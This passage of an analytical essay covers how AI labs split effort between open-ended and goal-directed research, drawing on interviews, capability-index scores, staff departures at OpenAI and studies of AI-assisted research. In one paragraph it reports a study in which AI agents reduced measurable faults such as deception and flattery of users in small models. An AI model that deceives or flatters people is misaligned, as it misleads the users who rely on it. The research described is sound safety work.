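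Dean also gave Latent Space an example of a goal that more compute alone will not reach, which is for a model to take the whole internet into account while it answers a question. Attention compares every token with every other, so a million tokens require about 10¹² comparisons and a trillion tokens would require about 10²⁴. No foreseeable number of chips could make up that trillion-fold difference. Dean expects better algorithms and systems to give the illusion of attending to everything, perhaps by narrowing trillions of tokens down to the few documents that matter.

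Dean and Sutskever both think the field needs new methods, but they disagree about how far the current ones will go in the meantime and whether the large labs are good places to look for replacements. The notes to Dean's interview summarise his view of past progress as "scaling wasn't blind". In his account, Transformers, reinforcement learning, chips and software all had to improve together, and each made the others more valuable.

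### How a lab can tell which idea is good

Patel objected that people had become convinced of the Transformer's value through larger and larger tests. If Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence (SSI), had 50 ideas, he asked, how would it know which was the next Transformer and which would break down, without the compute that other labs have?

Sutskever replied that the difference in compute is smaller than it looks. SSI had raised $3 billion and its rivals far more, but he said that much of the rivals' compute goes to serving customers and that many of their staff work on sales and product features. He also argued that a lab doing something different doesn't need the largest possible experiment to prove it. Patel said that, by public estimates, OpenAI alone was spending $5–6 billion a year on experiments, apart from the cost of serving customers. Sutskever answered that OpenAI divides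 this money among many kinds of work.

His reply is plausible for the early stages of testing. Suppose one full-size training run costs 100 units. For the same total cost, a lab could try 50 ideas at one unit each, then test the best five at ten units each. But some ideas only work well at full size, and the first round would eliminate them. Others do well in small tests and then stop improving. The scaling laws helped with this problem for the Transformer because researchers had measured it at many sizes. A new design has no such record, so a lab has to train it at several sizes before it can extrapolate.

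In *Position*, published in May 2026, Jairo Diaz-Rodriguez of York University in Toronto argues that machine learning should value ideas rather than higher scores or harder theorems. He defines an idea as a claim about how or why a system behaves, with stated limits. To test an idea, a researcher derives a "signature", a pattern that should appear in real models if the claim is correct, and then designs an experiment to look for it.

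One of his examples is mixup, a training method that blends pairs of examples and their labels. It is meant to encourage a model to behave roughly linearly between examples. If it works this way, the model's outputs should shift in proportion as one picture is gradually blended into another. A researcher can check this on an ordinary network without beating anyone's record. The test can also show that the idea is wrong, which is harder to do when the only result is a slightly better score that may have several causes.

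Diaz-Rodriguez thinks reviewers currently apply a "complexity premium" by treating large models and elaborate theory as signs of depth. This favours labs that can divide the work among many people. His proposal would let small groups contribute without a computing cluster and help them discard bad ideas early.

But he lists AlexNet, residual networks and GPT-3 as examples of the benchmark-driven style he wants to make less central. These are among the period's greatest successes, and their makers could not have explained in advance exactly why they would work. A rule requiring a clear mechanism might have slowed their work. His proposal is more convincing as a way to fund and publish cheap research alongside expensive projects than as a replacement for them.

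### Progress in the year after the interview

Progress did not slow after November 2025, though it should have if the old methods had been close to exhaustion. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The table gives its scores for some leading models. The last score is from Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026.

| Release | Model | Trained to reason | Score |
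|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 (OpenAI) | No | 126 |
| September 2024 | o1-mini (OpenAI) | Yes | 137 |
| February 2025 | GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | No | 138 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 (OpenAI) | Yes | 150 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | Yes | 153 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | Yes | 162 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | Yes | 174 |

The best score rose about 21 points in the year after Sutskever's interview, compared with a trend of 14 points a year since September 2024. More than half of that gain came after June. This is strong evidence against the view that large labs would soon stall. Sutskever's prediction was slightly different. He said current methods would "go some distance and then peter out", and that a system able to learn as well as a person was five to 20 years away.

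The earlier part of the record gives his side more support. Models without reasoning training improved by only about 6 points a year. Epoch AI estimates that the index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models and reinforcement learning spread. So a new training method, which labs then scaled, seems to have contributed a lot to the faster trend. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the method's effect, because labs probably put less work into other models once they turned to reasoning models.

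The index also cannot test Sutskever's main complaint, because it measures performance on benchmarks. He thinks labs train towards benchmarks without gaining the broader ability those benchmarks are supposed to measure. Dean told Latent Space that Google relies on private benchmarks that never appeared in its training data, partly for this reason. Even so, a critic who dismisses every higher score as the result of training for the benchmark would have to say what result would change his mind.

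In October 2026, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, Google attributed the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more compute and organisational investment. It said its internal index of capability had been rising at a steady rate. Luan's argument for concentrated projects would predict this. But "organisational investment" could include a good deal of research, and a company has reasons not to reveal a new method. The following month, The News International reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had taken charge of Google DeepMind's daily operations in August, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains. Neither Google nor Kavukcuoglu credited people working on problems of their own choosing.

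### How large labs divide their effort

No large lab has entirely given up either open-ended or goal-directed research, so in practice they argue over how much of each to do. Shazeer, who had worked under both systems at Google, told Patel he expected "some amount of top-down, some amount of bottom-up". Dean also steers research without assigning it. He keeps an internal set of slides called "Go, Jeff, Wacky Ideas", about things that new capabilities might make possible, and waits to see who wants to work on them.

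In 2026 OpenAI shifted resources from experimental work to the language models behind ChatGPT, according to *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026), a Financial Times report carried by the Irish Times and based on accounts from ten current and former employees. Sam Altman had declared a "code red" over the need to improve the chatbot in December 2025, after Google's Gemini 3 beat OpenAI's model on independent benchmarks.

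Researchers at OpenAI apply to senior executives for computing credits, whereas at Google Brain everyone was entitled to an equal share. People close to OpenAI said that the company often refused requests from researchers outside language models, or gave them too little compute to find out whether an idea worked. To executives, an idea that was not properly tested looks much the same as one that failed.

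Jerry Tworek, who had led OpenAI's work on reasoning, left in January 2026 after such a dispute. He wanted to work on continual learning, in which a model keeps learning from new data without losing what it knows. People close to him said the leadership rejected his requests for more staff and compute. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, reportedly disagreed with his approach and thought the existing language model design more promising. Their disagreement was scientific, and nobody yet knows who was right. Under a system of equal credits, Tworek could have started the work without the leadership's approval.

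In The Decoder's *OpenAI's former top researcher says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled*, Tworek says the problem affects the whole industry. He says all the big labs improve the same Transformer technology and sell products that most users can't tell apart. He blames the race for the best model, organisation charts that make it hard for teams to work together, and pay so high that researchers avoid risks that might cost them their jobs. High salaries helped bring researchers into labs where they could take risks in the 2010s, but if Tworek is right, even higher salaries now discourage risk-taking. But he also admires Anthropic for achieving so much through focus, with less compute and a smaller team than OpenAI, which is an argument for concentrating effort.

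Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, rejects this description of his company. He told the Financial Times that long-term, foundational research still gets most of its compute and investment, with "hundreds of bottom-up projects". Both accounts could be true, because Chen might count a better way to train the next language model as foundational research, while somebody working on video might see it as work on the main product. Without a breakdown of OpenAI's compute, outsiders can't tell how much of it goes to problems that researchers picked.

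The company made more cuts in March. Fidji Simo, then head of its applications business, told staff that they had become "distracted by side quests" and that fragmentation was slowing them down, according to Built In's *A Look at OpenAI's 'Side Quests'*. Dean had made almost the same complaint about Google in his memo. OpenAI had overtaken Google by concentrating on a few goals, but a few years later it had many more, including a web browser, a jobs platform and a shopping service.

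Most of the items on that list were products, so dropping them did not necessarily reduce research. Sora, OpenAI's video generator, was both a product and a research project. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported that the company announced the end of the app on 24 March, saying it wanted to narrow its focus and its use of people and computers. Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026) adds that the app was unprofitable, drew complaints about deepfakes and carried legal risk ahead of a possible stock market listing. But the team moved on to models that simulate the physical world for use in robotics, according to Tech Brew.

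Other exploratory groups lost their independence. *OpenAI乱套了，11员大将集体跑路* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, covers 11 senior departures from OpenAI since April. It reports that the company that month folded OpenAI for Science, a team of about ten people, into the group that builds Codex, its coding tool. Bill Peebles, who led Sora and was among those who left, wrote in his farewell that it is easy to fall into the trap of doing only what matters most, and that a research lab can develop over the long term only by keeping its exploration varied. He had just lost his project, so he was not neutral, but OpenAI's history gives his argument some support, since it built GPT-3 on an unplanned interest of Radford's.

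### New labs founded for long-term research

Some researchers who could not get what they wanted inside a large lab have found investors to fund it. SSI, the clearest example, raised its $3 billion without a product. Sutskever told Patel that its valuation had reached $32 billion when Meta tried to buy it. He refused, but his co-founder left for Meta. When asked how the company would make money, he said it was concentrating on research and that the answer would "reveal itself".

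SSI's stated aim is to build a safe superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than people. It originally planned to do this directly and avoid the "rat race" of releasing products every few months. By November 2025 Sutskever was less sure of that plan. He had come to think that people can't properly imagine powerful AI until they see it, which favours releasing systems gradually. He described SSI's research as an attempt to find out whether some ideas about generalisation were correct.

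SSI's work is basic research, but only partly bottom-up, because its founder, Sutskever, chose the question. Employees join a search that is already defined, much as new members of the AlphaFold team did at DeepMind. The same is probably true of other companies started by well-known researchers, such as LeCun's. These labs widen the range of problems the industry works on, but they don't necessarily give their employees more freedom than Google does.

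Early results are weak evidence of whether the approach works. Thinking Machines, another new lab that Patel said might take a different approach, released two models in July 2026. The better one scored 150 on Epoch AI's index, about the same as GPT-5 eleven months earlier, so a new company can get within about a year of the leaders. But to support Sutskever's argument, one of these labs would have to do something the leaders can't, and SSI has given itself many years.

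A lab without products also depends on its investors' patience. Google's profits funded Google Brain's research. Safe Superintelligence (SSI) has more money than any academic group, but it has nothing to sell if its ideas turn out to be wrong.

### What changes when AI does some of the research

All these arguments assume that good researchers are scarce and that a lab must decide what each of them should do. AI systems that can do research would ease that shortage. The best evidence that they already do comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

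*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes the work behind this estimate. A small team spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal performance data, training compute, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

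The headline figure is uncertain. The acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 times when METR included other labs' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI around twice as quickly as a year earlier, which is a broader claim than the evidence supports. Much of that evidence concerns the kind of task that goal-directed projects are full of, with a clear answer and a score that an AI system can check before trying again.

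Other parts of research may hold the whole process back. If coding takes a share s of a researcher's time and AI makes it k times faster, the overall speed-up is

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

If coding takes up half of a researcher's time, making it ten times faster speeds up their work overall by a factor of only about 1.8, and even instant coding would only double the pace. Thomas Kwa of METR examined this kind of limit in a personal essay and noted that some of his colleagues disagreed with his assumptions. One participant in the discussion said they could test more product ideas at lower cost but found good ones about as often as before.

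For the same reason, the amount of work that AI does is a poor measure of its contribution. *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted 3.1 workdays by AI agents for every human workday in September 2026. The figure doesn't show how many of the agents' workdays produced anything a researcher would have wanted.

Two studies from August 2026 distinguish solving a given problem from choosing a good one. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents work as safety researchers at Anthropic. The agents reduced ten measurable faults, such as deception and flattery of the user, in small open models. Their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. This was goal-directed research, because people had picked the faults and the agents had a score to show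 whether a method worked.

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton tested the other skill by asking models to pick the better safety research proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Random guessing on 92 pairs would typically score within about five points of 50%, so 60% is only a little better than guessing. Newer models have not clearly improved. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored below chance.

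This result bears more directly on bottom-up research, in which people must decide what is worth doing before they have a score to guide them. It has its own weakness, because the labels record experts' opinions rather than how the projects turned out. Many experts in 2010 would have given a low rating to a proposal to train a large neural network on photographs. A model's judgments can therefore differ from the experts' without being wrong, but if they match little better than chance, they are probably not useful.

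Poor judgment about which ideas will succeed also matters less if ideas are easy to test. At the 2% success rate that Shazeer quoted for a brilliant researcher's ideas, a lab that tests ten times as many ideas of the same quality will find ten times as many good ones. Automated researchers might therefore make broad exploration practical again, even if their judgment is poor. But every experiment still needs chips, and automated researchers would compete with the main training run for them, as Google's human researchers already do.

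Automated researchers might also all have similar ideas. Sutskever told Patel that he expected diminishing returns from making copies of himself, because a lab benefits most from people who think differently. He believes models from different companies resemble one another because they learned from much the same text. He suggested having agents compete on a problem, so that each has a reason to try something the others haven't. Without some such arrangement, a company could run a million automated researchers and explore a narrower range of ideas than the few hundred people at Google Brain once did.
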